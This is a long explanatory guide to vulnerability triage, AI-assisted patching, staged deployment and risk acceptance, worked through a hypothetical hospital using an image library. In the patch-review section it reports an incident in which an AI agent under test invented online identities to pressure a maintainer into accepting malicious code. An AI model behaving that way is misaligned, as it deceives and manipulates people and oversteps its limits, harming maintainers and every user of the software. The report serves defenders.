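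None of the questions in the table concerns what the machine is used for, so a gateway that serves the emergency department gets the same deadline as one that holds last year's training slides. CERT/CC's general tree for operators includes the effect on people and on the organisation's work. CISA may have left this out because a rule for a hundred agencies has to be easy to look up. The hospital doesn't have that constraint and should add the question, at least to decide which of two jobs with a three-day deadline to do first.

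### Whether three days is realistic

The three-day deadline is much shorter than earlier federal deadlines, which averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Organisations in general take longer than that. CISA cites Verizon's finding that they fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days.

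CISA replies that the short deadline applies to few flaws. It examined one large, unnamed agency and found that 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hopes the time saved on the 60% will offset the extra work of fixing the 1% quickly. He also says CISA discussed the deadlines with a few agencies beforehand and chose three days over 24 hours because agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to prepare.

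If the hospital's 3,000 flaws were distributed in the same way, about 30 would be due in three days, 1,800 could wait for an upgrade, and the remaining 1,170 would have deadlines of 14 or 60 days. But the number of flaws is a poor measure of the work, because one update may fix all 30 urgent flaws, or one flaw may be in 30 machines from different vendors. Data from one agency on one date is also weak evidence about a hundred others.

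Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, thinks three-day deadlines will be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. But he likes the directive's clarity, because under the old rules it was "always a little mysterious" why some KEV flaws had a deadline of one day or seven.

The legal alert calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It objects that the three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation exists, and that the directive doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The table partly answers the last objection, because an exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control gets three days even without a KEV entry. The alert also warns that people may mistake the directive for a schedule that every organisation should follow. That concern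 seems fair, since a hospital with two IT staff on duty at the weekend could struggle to meet a three-day deadline.

Agencies had three days, until 29 October, to deal with the PHP flaws. Because PHP is often part of other products, they had to find out which of their applications contained it, press contractors and service providers for updates, confirm that the running servers had the new code, and look for intruders. A deadline this short may mean switching systems off. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA advised anyone who couldn't update at once to take PHP-based systems offline.

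The directive is also deliberately less strict about machines inside the network. CISA's reason is that attackers who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly chosen settings, so patching does less to stop them than tighter settings, separated networks and stronger login checks. This reasoning supports shifting effort from patching to those measures, so an organisation that defers internal patches without taking them is left with the risk of the unpatched flaws and no added protection.

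### How often attackers use published flaws

The case for deferring most flaws depends on attackers ignoring most of them. The best recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Between January and August 2026, Google saw attackers exploit 141 of the flaws disclosed that year, or 0.23%, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Those figures imply about 60,800 disclosures.

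The true share is certainly higher, because Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers had little time to use the newest flaws. July and August brought more than 21,000 disclosures, over a third of the total. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that VulnCheck found the median exploited flaw entered its catalogue 80 days after publication. Even if the share tripled, it would still be below 1%.

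The hospital can also use the rate to check its sorting. If its 1,800 deferred flaws were as risky as the average flaw, about four would be exploited somewhere. If many more than four later appear in KEV, the staff should find out which answers they got wrong, starting with those about exposure.

The average number of flaws exploited each month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, and the rest, which attackers first used after disclosure, rose from 2.5 to seven. Google suspects that attackers use AI to study patches and proofs of concept, which would make the days after an update comes out more dangerous. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, but a single month isn't enough to establish a trend.

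VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year are less alarming. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200, even though far more flaws were being published. So the number of urgent flaws grew much less than the total. However, the data end in June, before the steepest rise in CVEs.

A rating that considers more than technical severity can narrow the search considerably. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google uses its own risk ratings in place of CVSS, and that only about 3% of disclosed flaws are high-risk. Yet Google rated 75 of the flaws exploited in those eight months high-risk, about half its total of 141 exploited flaws. That share may be inflated if Google raises ratings after it sees attacks.

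### Whether AI-found flaws are more urgent

Google rated the flaws it thinks AI probably discovered as low risk less often than other flaws, but it didn't rate them above medium risk any more often. It rated 39% of them low and 58% medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Half of the flaws AI probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others.

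Google attributes much of the difference to which software researchers choose to examine. Someone who uses an AI agent to audit remote-access software will find more serious flaws than someone who scans hobby projects. The figures don't show that AI is inherently more likely to find dangerous flaws, or that it would find a higher share of them in Framelet than a human reviewer would.

Attackers very quickly exploited a flaw that Hacktron's AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. The flaw let anyone run commands without logging in, and Google saw one group use it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. But a flaw like that in software built for remote access would attract attackers no matter who found it. Google calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

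VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. It says this rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for all flaws in the period. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web.

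VulnCheck's 1.3% is almost six times Google's 0.23%, but the companies counted different things. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in six months, apparently including older ones first seen exploited in that period. That total equals 1.4% of the roughly 36,000 CVEs SOCRadar counted for those months. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in 2026. If VulnCheck's overall rate includes old flaws and its AI rate mostly covers new ones, AI-found flaws may be somewhat more attractive to attackers than a comparison of those two rates suggests.

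Both counts also miss many AI-found flaws, partly because cloud companies often fix them without requesting a CVE. For now, the hospital has no good reason to treat a published flaw as more or less urgent because an AI found it. It can judge urgency much better by whether a stranger can reach the flaw and what they would gain from it.

### What the aids miss

All four aids work best on published flaws. In the weeks between the researcher's message and the advisory, Framelet's flaw has no CVE, so it can't have a KEV entry or an EPSS score, and CISA has published no answers about it. A program that looks it up and finds nothing could easily put it at the bottom of the queue. The volunteers and the server company have to answer the questions themselves, and should take "not in KEV" to mean that they don't know whether the flaw is being exploited. They should also consider how easily someone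 else could find it. If two researchers with ordinary AI tools have already reported it, an attacker with the same tools may have found it too.

CISA can add even a well-known flaw to its KEV catalogue after attacks have begun. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on PHP nine days before CISA listed the flaw. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. An agency that waited for the listing would have acted only after the busiest days of attacks.

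A flaw can also be in a component of another product. The hospital's inventory probably lists a document-scanning server but not the image library inside it, so a search for Framelet's CVE would find no affected machines. The company that makes the server has to tell its customers about the flaw or give them a list of the server's components.

Minor flaws can be dangerous in combination. Suppose Framelet has a flaw that reveals where the program keeps things in memory, and another that lets an attacker overwrite a few bytes. On its own, the leak reveals nothing valuable and scores 5.3. Without the leak, the attacker doesn't know which bytes to change, so the overwrite can only crash the program, and only under unusual conditions. It scores 5.9. In the directive's table, both flaws count as exposed, not automatable and partial, so the deadline for fixing each on the gateway is 60 days. But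 an attacker who uses the leak to aim the overwrite can run commands. If that attack is reliable enough to automate, both flaws should be fixed within three days.

The medium-severity AhsayCBS flaw may be an example of this. It was a weakness in how the product checks who is logging in, and CISA listed it together with a critical flaw in the same product that lets an attacker run commands. An attacker could plausibly use the first flaw to get in and the second to take over, though the listing alone doesn't prove that anyone did.

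The parts of a chain can also be in different products. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an old flaw in libuser, a Linux component, that attackers can use only if they are already on the machine. CISA set a two-week deadline for fixing it, compared with three days for a flaw in Microsoft's database server. The longer deadline is sensible for a machine that nobody has broken into. On the hospital's gateway, though, an attacker who had gained limited access through another program could use the libuser flaw to take full control.

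Scoring flaws one at a time does not reveal such chains, and checking every combination by hand is impractical, since forty minor flaws make 780 pairs. An AI tool could reasonably propose the most promising pairs and try to build a working attack from each. If an attack works on a clean build, the volunteers should move both flaws to the front of the queue, but pairs for which the tool finds no working attack may still be dangerous.

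## Accepting, testing and installing a fix

The researcher's AI tool also wrote a patch for Framelet, which she has sent to the volunteers, who have to decide whether it is correct. Once they release it and the server company builds it into an update, the hospital has to decide whether and how soon to install it. These decisions are separate because a correct patch can still stop a ward from scanning, and an update can install smoothly without fixing the flaw.

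### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Slightly simplified, the faulty part of Framelet looks like this:

```c
unsigned char row[16384];
Image *img = open_image(path);
uint32_t w = img->width;            /* comes from the file */
uint32_t b = img->bytes_per_pixel;  /* 1 for grey, 3 or 4 for colour */
read_bytes(img, row, w * b);
close_image(img);
```

The first line sets aside 16,384 bytes for one row of the picture, and `read_bytes` fills it. The researcher's doctored file is a grey image with a false width of 70,000, so Framelet writes 70,000 bytes into that space. An AI tool might propose any of these patches, to go just before `read_bytes`:

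| Patch | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `if (w > 16384) { close_image(img); return BAD_IMAGE; }` | Blocks the demonstration but not the cause | A colour image 10,000 pixels wide still writes at least 30,000 bytes |
| `if (w > 2000) { close_image(img); return BAD_IMAGE; }` | Breaks legitimate use | An A4 page at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 pixels wide, so Framelet rejects ordinary scans |
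| `if (w > 16384 / b) return BAD_IMAGE;` | Adds a new flaw | Framelet never closes the files it rejects |

All of them stop the doctored file, and all would also pass Framelet's tests if those consist of a dozen thumbnail pictures. The unclosed files matter because Linux commonly lets a program keep only 1,024 files open, so a stranger who uploads about a thousand doctored images could stop the server from opening any more files. The correct patch is `if (w > 16384 / b) { close_image(img); return BAD_IMAGE; }`, which differs from the last one in the table only by the call to `close_image`.

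Researchers call a patch plausible if it stops the demonstration of the flaw and passes the project's tests, and *PatchIsland* (2026) uses the term this way. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a plausible patch can leave the flaw reachable by another route, so these checks can show that a patch is bad but can't prove that it fixes the flaw.

People make this mistake too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the project added a check that each file's path begins with the folder's path. For a folder called `/tmp/x/target`, that check also accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters. The project corrected this in 2025 by requiring a separator after the folder's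 name.

### How often plausible patches fail a stricter check

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams ran AI systems that found and patched flaws in open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK*. They also gave the flaws, with working demonstrations, to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts then read every patch that passed the automatic checks.

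Later studies have used other strict checks. Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities, then told another agent to attack the patched program. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports how AI patches to ordinary bugs in Python projects fared when stronger tests were available.

| Patches that passed the first checks | Stricter check | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
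| 53 by Claude Code (Zhang and colleagues) | Expert review | 20 (38%) |
| 57 by MultiRetrieval (Zhang and colleagues) | Expert review | 26 (46%) |
| 99 by Claude Haiku 4.5 (Iranmanesh and colleagues) | A new attack | 41 (41%) |
| 14,446 by 39 agents (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) | Stronger tests | 2,682 (19%) |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The 41% may be too high, because the researchers checked that each new attack worked but not that it was different from the last one. Haiku is also a small model. No row shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 write a wrong security patch, but their rate is probably lower.

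The best competition systems did better than the simple agents. Experts accepted 84% of the patches from Team Atlanta, which won, and 79% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. Both teams checked patches against several demonstrations when they had them. Shellphish had no wrong patches, perhaps because its system filtered them strictly and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes before submitting. Two other teams had only 32% and 23% of their patches right, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two challenges.

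Since the final, the finalists have been making their systems open source, and AI patching has become a commercial product. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that customers of Claude Security had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but it didn't report how many of the patches were correct. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and a patch took two weeks on average. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers, whose extra time isn't necessarily wasted.

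Agents are better at keeping a program working than at making it safe. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) scored 319 AI patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The patches averaged 0.83 for preserving functionality but 0.25 for security, and just over half used a fundamentally wrong repair strategy. The models fixed endless loops most often, in 45% of attempts, and never fixed a missing input check, the kind of flaw Framelet has. But in DARPA's final, no system patched any of four endless loops in Java programs, so the type of flaw is a poor guide to which patches need a careful review.

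Human patches provide a rough baseline for judging AI patches. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% left the flaw partly open and 5% added a new one. Maintainers had presumably already accepted those patches, so a fair comparison would use AI patches that had also passed review. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes a serious human mistake, an incomplete 2020 fix to the Python library PyYAML that still let attackers run code and led to a second CVE.

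It isn't yet clear whether developers who patch with AI help do worse than those who patch alone. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) expected AI help to produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In their pilot, eight PhD students produced two fake fixes without AI and none with it. The pilot was far too small to settle the question, and it used an old model, gpt-4o-mini. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with 60 developers.

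### Reviewing a patch

The volunteers can start with a mechanical check from *The History Is the Detector* (2026). The demonstration must work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once they remove the patch. The last step shows that the patch, not some other change to the machine, stopped the demonstration from working. All 23 AI patches in that study passed, but the researchers warn that the check doesn't measure correctness. The volunteers should also confirm that the demonstration ran, because there will be no crash either if the patched Framelet doesn't compile or the image file is missing. Iranmanesh and colleagues record such runs as inconclusive rather than as passes.

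The volunteers should next check that the patch fixes the root cause, starting by writing down the rule that the faulty code broke. For Framelet, the rule is that one row never receives more than 16,384 bytes. They then compare the patch with that rule instead of with the researcher's file, which exposes the patch that doesn't account for colour images. The two simpler agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often treated the symptom. Given an endless loop, they tended to add a fixed limit on repetitions and leave the faulty stopping condition unchanged.

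The same error may also exist nearby. One of the final's projects, the web server library mongoose, combines its source files into one large file for compiling. The crash reports named the small files, so the two simpler agents patched those and missed the combined one. But AI can be very good at finding such copies. In another project, shadowsocks, the organisers had planted five copies of one flaw in a single function, and some of the competing systems fixed all of them, including copies they had no demonstration of. The volunteers could ask a model to list every place where Framelet uses a width from a file, then check the list with a plain text search.

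A second AI agent can also attack the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system repeats this for up to four rounds, and the patch has to block every attack found so far. On average, the final patches blocked 85% of the attack routes that the project's official fix closes, compared with 78% for patches written in a single pass. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. The agent was still finding new attacks on four programs in the last round, so the volunteers can't be sure that none remain when the search ends.

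Regression tests check that the patch doesn't break anything that used to work. The volunteers should add the doctored image to Framelet's tests permanently, along with legitimate images just below the limit in grey and colour. A test with an A4 scan would have exposed the 2,000-pixel limit. Existing tests often miss subtler damage. Zhang and colleagues found that one patch from the simpler agents stopped a crash in an image library but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour. Another changed where links in unpacked archives pointed. Reviewers should also check for weakened security, even in patches for ordinary bugs. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found that an older open model, Llama 3.3, sometimes replaced a program's encryption with something weaker.

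If the hospital's server contains a two-year-old version of Framelet, the volunteers or the server company may have to adapt the patch to the old code, which developers call backporting. The old version might store colour images differently, so the same line could compile but enforce the wrong limit. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) started with 634 backports but found only 45 with an old version that builds, a test that runs and a working demonstration. The best tool, PortGPT, succeeded on 36 of the 45. The tools couldn't run anything while they worked, and would probably do better if they could. The larger problem is that for most old versions nobody has a ready way to test the result.

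The volunteers should also consider who submitted the patch. A stranger may well send a good one, but the volunteers should read all of it, including changes to build scripts and test files, and ask about anything unrelated to the flaw. Several new accounts urging them to hurry are a bad sign. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent under test had invented online identities to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

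### What an AI reviewer adds

If the two volunteers let a model do this review, it may accept wrong patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. At low effort, Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches, and Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78%. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% and Haiku 51%.

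The reviewers did much better on correct patches, rejecting them in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%, across all models and settings. An objection is therefore worth reading, but an approval is weak evidence that a patch is correct. If 19 of every 100 plausible patches are wrong, as in the table's last row, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches would let about nine through. Opus cost about nine cents per review, cheap enough to run on every patch.

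These were ordinary bugs, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the failing test checks, so some of the accepted patches were arguably fine. The researchers include staff of a company whose software uses this kind of AI review, so they had no commercial reason to make it look weak. Using AI review in addition to human reviewers, as curl does, seems sensible. According to daniel.haxx.se, the project runs two AI review tools on proposed changes, and the tools regularly find problems that its developers then fix.

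### Installing in stages

Once the server company ships its update, the hospital's IT staff need to find out whether it works with their own scanners, network and patient records. They don't need to repeat the volunteers' review. They should first install the update in a test environment, a copy of the server that nobody depends on. There they can scan a page on each model of scanner, upload a referral letter, and check that the pages and the letter reach the right record. If they have the doctored image, they can also open it on the isolated copy to confirm that the update blocks it.

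A test copy never matches the real system exactly, so the next step is to install the fix on a small group of real machines first. The hospital has only four servers. The staff could update the internal server in the morning, because only three clerks use it, and the gateway that same afternoon, because strangers can attack it. They could refuse outside images until the gateway is updated.

The first group of machines to receive an update reliably reveals only faults that affect most machines. If an update breaks one machine in 50, a group of ten has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>) of including a broken one, and a 95% chance requires about 150 machines. An organisation with thousands of computers should therefore choose a varied group, with old and new hardware and different software, rather than only the IT department's laptops. The server company can start with a few willing customers,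 who give it a more varied sample than any one hospital could.

The staff should decide before installation what would make them stop, such as a fall in the number of pages scanned per hour or a rise in errors. Some faults develop slowly, so the staff should monitor memory and open files as well as complaints from the wards. For example, a version of Framelet that never closes rejected files might work for weeks before it reached the limit on open files. The staff should also confirm that each server is running the new code. Nathan Smolenski argues in Help Net Security's *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow* that teams should measure how long an exploitable flaw stays open on their own machines, until they have verified the fix. He is head of security at Qualys, which sells patching software.

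To roll back to the old version, the staff need a saved copy of the server and should practise restoring it, because an update may convert the database to a format the old version can't read. Rolling back also brings the flaw back, so the gateway would have to start refusing outside images again.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the cost of delay

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. The update contained detection rules, not a patch, but it shows what can happen when a supplier updates every machine at once. The new rules referred to a 21st value, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the update through.

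CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version behind, but that setting applied to the program and not to the rules. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would probably have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and let customers control when they receive them.

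CrowdStrike had a reason to send rules quickly, since they help Falcon recognise new attacks. Patches involve the same trade-off between speed and testing. Attackers were already trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the fixes came out, so each day of testing would give them another day to attack unpatched systems.

Suppose a successful attack would stop the hospital's scanning for 240 hours, and an untested update has a 2% chance of breaking a server that takes 48 hours to repair. Skipping the test then causes an average of 0.02 × 48 = 0.96 hours of downtime. If the test would catch the fault, it is worthwhile as long as the delay raises the chance of a successful attack by less than 0.96 / 240, or 0.4 percentage points.

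| | Gateway | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack per day of delay | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss per day of delay | 2.4 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Longest worthwhile test if repair takes 48 hours | about 10 hours | 40 days |
| Longest worthwhile test if rollback takes 2 hours | 24 minutes | 40 hours |

The percentages are invented, and a real hospital could only guess at its own. But the table shows that the right amount of testing can differ a hundredfold between two servers with the same flaw, and that a working rollback lets the hospital install much sooner. Anthropic's advice to shorten patch testing and deployment therefore makes most sense for exposed machines that can recover quickly. A hospital that can't roll back patches should fix that before it cuts its testing.

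### When to install without approval

Automatic installation is reasonable when the usual supplier releases the update in stages and the staff can restore the machine, or do without it for a while, if the update fails. The case is strongest for machines that face the internet, where waiting until Monday for somebody to approve the update is riskiest. Web browsers and office laptops usually qualify. The hospital's gateway could also qualify if the staff have a saved copy and the clinics can send letters another way for a few hours.

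A person should approve an update if it can't be reversed, if the machine controls physical equipment, or if many other systems depend on the machine, as they do on the server that checks everyone's password. Staff also shouldn't let every server update itself at the same time, even if each one qualifies to update without approval.

Smolenski suggests starting with low-risk machines and moving up one tier at a time. At first, the software prepares each change and a person approves it. He says Qualys rolled out more than 150 million patches in the past year, 40 million of them with no human involvement, and that customers rolled back fewer than 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 40,000 rollbacks across 40 million patches, but only about three a year at a hospital that installs 3,000. The figure comes from the seller and leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that staff repaired without rolling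 back. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a failure like CrowdStrike's, because a supplier can send thousands of harmless updates before one stops every machine at once.

All of this assumes that a maintainer or vendor has accepted the patch. If the hospital lets an AI tool rewrite Framelet on its server, nobody has reviewed the change, and the server company's next update may overwrite it. The hospital would do better to have the tool block the dangerous images until the official update arrives, because staff can lift the block in minutes if it stops legitimate scans.

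## Deciding to leave a flaw unfixed

The hospital can't install every update, and some flaws never get one. On 28 October 2026 Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, told a conference in Washington that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. He also said he needs to see proof before he tells anybody to do something, by which he meant evidence showing that an attacker can exploit the flaw and which systems it would affect.

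### Why most flaws can wait

Teams have more flaws to fix than they can manage. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, and organisations are also taking longer to fix them. Known attacks involve only a small percentage of published flaws, so a team that works through every published flaw spends most of its time on ones that nobody will attack. Gazlay would rather teams spent some of that time on login checks and separated networks, because attackers are "still just walking in" with the tools they already know.

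A repair can also do more harm than the flaw. Suppose the hospital's internal server has a minor flaw whose repair would stop scanning for 4 hours, while a successful attack would stop it for 240. The repair is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by at least 4 / 240, or 1.7 percentage points. The next major upgrade will include the repair anyway, so if the staff put the chance of a successful attack before then at 0.1%, they should wait. Federal agencies may do the same with some flaws of this kind, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026).

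### How a harmless flaw becomes dangerous

That 0.1% can change. Gazlay said in the same talk that his team had used a leading AI model to turn a "relatively minor" flaw in some widely used software, one that could only crash or stall it, into remote code execution. Anyone who had earlier closed that flaw as "only a crash" would have been right at the time.

FFmpeg, an open-source library that decodes video in browsers, phones and streaming services, had a similar case in June 2026. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers used a crash in one of FFmpeg's decoders to run commands on two kinds of media server by uploading a single 50 KB file. Clubic's *Le logiciel invisible derrière YouTube, VLC, Netflix et vos serveurs médias* points out that the attack works only if the server has switched off address randomisation, which hides where a program keeps things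 in memory, or if the attacker has a second flaw to get around it. Most modern systems have address randomisation on, which limits the danger.

But people do find second flaws of roughly that kind. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVN0XWJM* (2026) describes one, in another obscure FFmpeg decoder, that might leak neighbouring memory to an attacker. Nobody has shown that the two flaws can be used together, though perhaps this hasn't been tried.

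Looking for flaws has become cheap. The security startup depthfirst says its AI agent found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, some more than 20 years old, for about $1,000, or $48 each (*21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*). That is the vendor's own figure, and it covers only the computing cost of finding the flaws. Turning them into attacks takes more work, and the company describes doing so for only one.

Exposure changes too, usually for reasons unrelated to security. The hospital might merge with a clinic and join the two networks, or let the clerks work from home. Whoever makes that decision probably won't know that the choice to defer 1,800 flaws depended on the old arrangement.

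Gazlay's demand for proof makes sense for an official whose orders bind about a hundred agencies, because a needless order wastes time in all of them. For the hospital, a lack of proof often means only that nobody has tried, but it is still a good reason to wait as long as somebody keeps watching for proof.

### The grounds and their evidence

| Ground | Evidence to ask for | How it stops being true |
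|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't include the vulnerable code | The contents and build settings of the version that shipped | A later version restores the code |
| Attackers can't reach the code | A trace from every input, and knowledge of how customers use the product | A new feature calls the code |
| The feature is off | The setting on each running machine | An update or an administrator turns it on |
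| The system is isolated | A scan from outside, and a list of every way files get in | Someone opens a port or plugs in a USB stick |
| The product is about to retire | A date, a paid order for the replacement, and a person who will switch it off | The project slips |
| The repair costs more than the harm | Estimates of both, and the chance of attack at which they balance | Attacks become likelier, or the repair becomes cheaper |

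A machine can collect most of the evidence for the first and third grounds, but it has to check the running system, because a manual describes only the default settings. It also has to find every copy of the flawed software. Clubic warns that forgotten copies of FFmpeg, inside old appliances or software packages that nobody has updated since 2022, are often the most exposed.

Retirement is probably the easiest reason to abuse. Staff can use "We're replacing it soon" to justify leaving a server unpatched for years, and a server that has been replaced but is still plugged in is as vulnerable as before. The cost argument is hard to check because both numbers are guesses, so it helps to write down the balance point. If staff have recorded 1.7%, they know that an estimate of 0.2% wouldn't change their decision but an estimate of 3% would. The cost of repair can be far higher for equipment that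 can't be stopped.

### VEX: telling customers that a product isn't affected

Suppose the server company also sells a label printer whose copy of Framelet was built without the image decoder. Customers' scanning programs detect Framelet's version number and report the width flaw in every printer. The company can answer all these reports with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable note about whether a given flaw affects a given product. A speaker quoted in PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard* called it a "negative security advisory".

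CISA (2022) allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. "Not affected" can come with one of five justifications:

| Justification | Example with the printer |
|---|---|
| Component not present | The printer contains a different package with a similar name |
| Vulnerable code not present | The company built Framelet without the image decoder |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The decoder is there, but nothing in the printer calls it |
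| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The printer decodes only the logo that the company put in it |
| Inline mitigations already exist | The printer's own software rejects very wide images first |

The first example is a common scanner mistake. According to Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, the code covers flaws that a scanner matched by name to the wrong package.

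The documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability-management tool, recommends working down the list of justifications, because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. The company can prove the first two by listing what is in the printer. Alrich (2023) objects that the other three require proving a negative. To show that nothing ever calls the decoder, for example, the company would have to rule out every route to it.

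A script can draft some of these statements. A guide from ProteanOS includes one that marks a product as unaffected because its makers built it with the vulnerable feature disabled. According to the guide, claims about a running system, such as a claim that a network service never starts, are harder to automate. The security vendor SecPod argues that someone who understands the product has to examine these cases, then publish the conclusion so that customers don't repeat the work with less knowledge.

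A VEX statement is only its issuer's assertion, and it covers one version. In an example from CISA (2022), a company declares version 4.2 of its product unaffected by Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library, because it removed the vulnerable code before shipping. Version 4.3 would need its own check. If the machine matters, the hospital should ask the issuer for its evidence.

Issuing a VEX statement is also optional. CISA (2023) describes it as a business decision for most suppliers and possibly a more individual one for independent developers, so Framelet's volunteers can decline. CISA has moved the web page for its *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document* (2022) to its archive of possibly outdated material, but suppliers such as Docker still use the five justification codes.

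VEX has no justification for calling a product unaffected because it is about to be retired or would cost too much to repair. The hospital's firewall doesn't count as an inline mitigation, because SPDX's *VexJustificationType*, part of a standard for describing software components, requires the protection to be built into the product. The product is therefore affected in all these cases. When no justification fits, DevGuard advises repairing the flaw or accepting the risk.

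### Recording an accepted risk

Many flaws stay open without anyone deciding to accept the risk. *Bug 2401840* (Roy, 2025) is a high-priority ticket, opened on 6 October 2025, for an FFmpeg flaw in EPEL 9, a Fedora collection of extra Linux packages. Its status is "new", and its last recorded change was made the minute Roy opened it. The packagers may have had a good reason to leave the flaw alone, but users can't find it in the ticket.

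Now suppose one of the hospital's four servers holds only old scans, and the company no longer makes updates for that model. The hospital could record its decision about the Framelet flaw like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Framelet image width, CVSS 9.8. A doctored image can run commands on the server |
| Decision | Leave unpatched until the server is switched off on 26 February 2027 |
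| Reason | No update exists for this model, and moving the archive early would close the records office for two weeks |
| Evidence | Outside scan of 12 November found no open port. Test uploads failed from every account. No stored image has a row above 16,384 bytes. Replacement ordered and paid for |
| Mitigation | Uploads and imports off. Firewall rule 212 admits only the records office |
| Remaining risk | An intruder on a records office computer could turn uploads back on |
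| Owner | Anne Baker, head of medical records, accepted on 16 November 2026 |
| Review date | 14 December 2026, then monthly |
| Reopen at once if | The flaw enters KEV, the upload setting or rule 212 changes, the retirement date slips, or the company releases an update |

The check of stored images is easy to forget. Even with uploads switched off, a doctored file that somebody uploaded last year would still trigger an attack on the server when a clerk opened it.

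The record names the firewall rule because DevGuard's documentation warns that nobody can audit a mitigation they can't locate, and that if someone later removes the mitigation, the justification becomes false without anyone noticing. The owner is the head of medical records rather than an IT technician, because her office would lose the archive. The IT staff can estimate the risk but shouldn't accept it on her behalf.

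An AI tool could draft nearly all of this from the inventory, the scan results and the purchase order. It could then check KEV and the firewall every morning, and try to upload a harmless image every night. If the upload succeeds, the mitigation has failed, whatever the settings page shows. A missed test should also trigger an alert, because otherwise it could be mistaken for a blocked upload.

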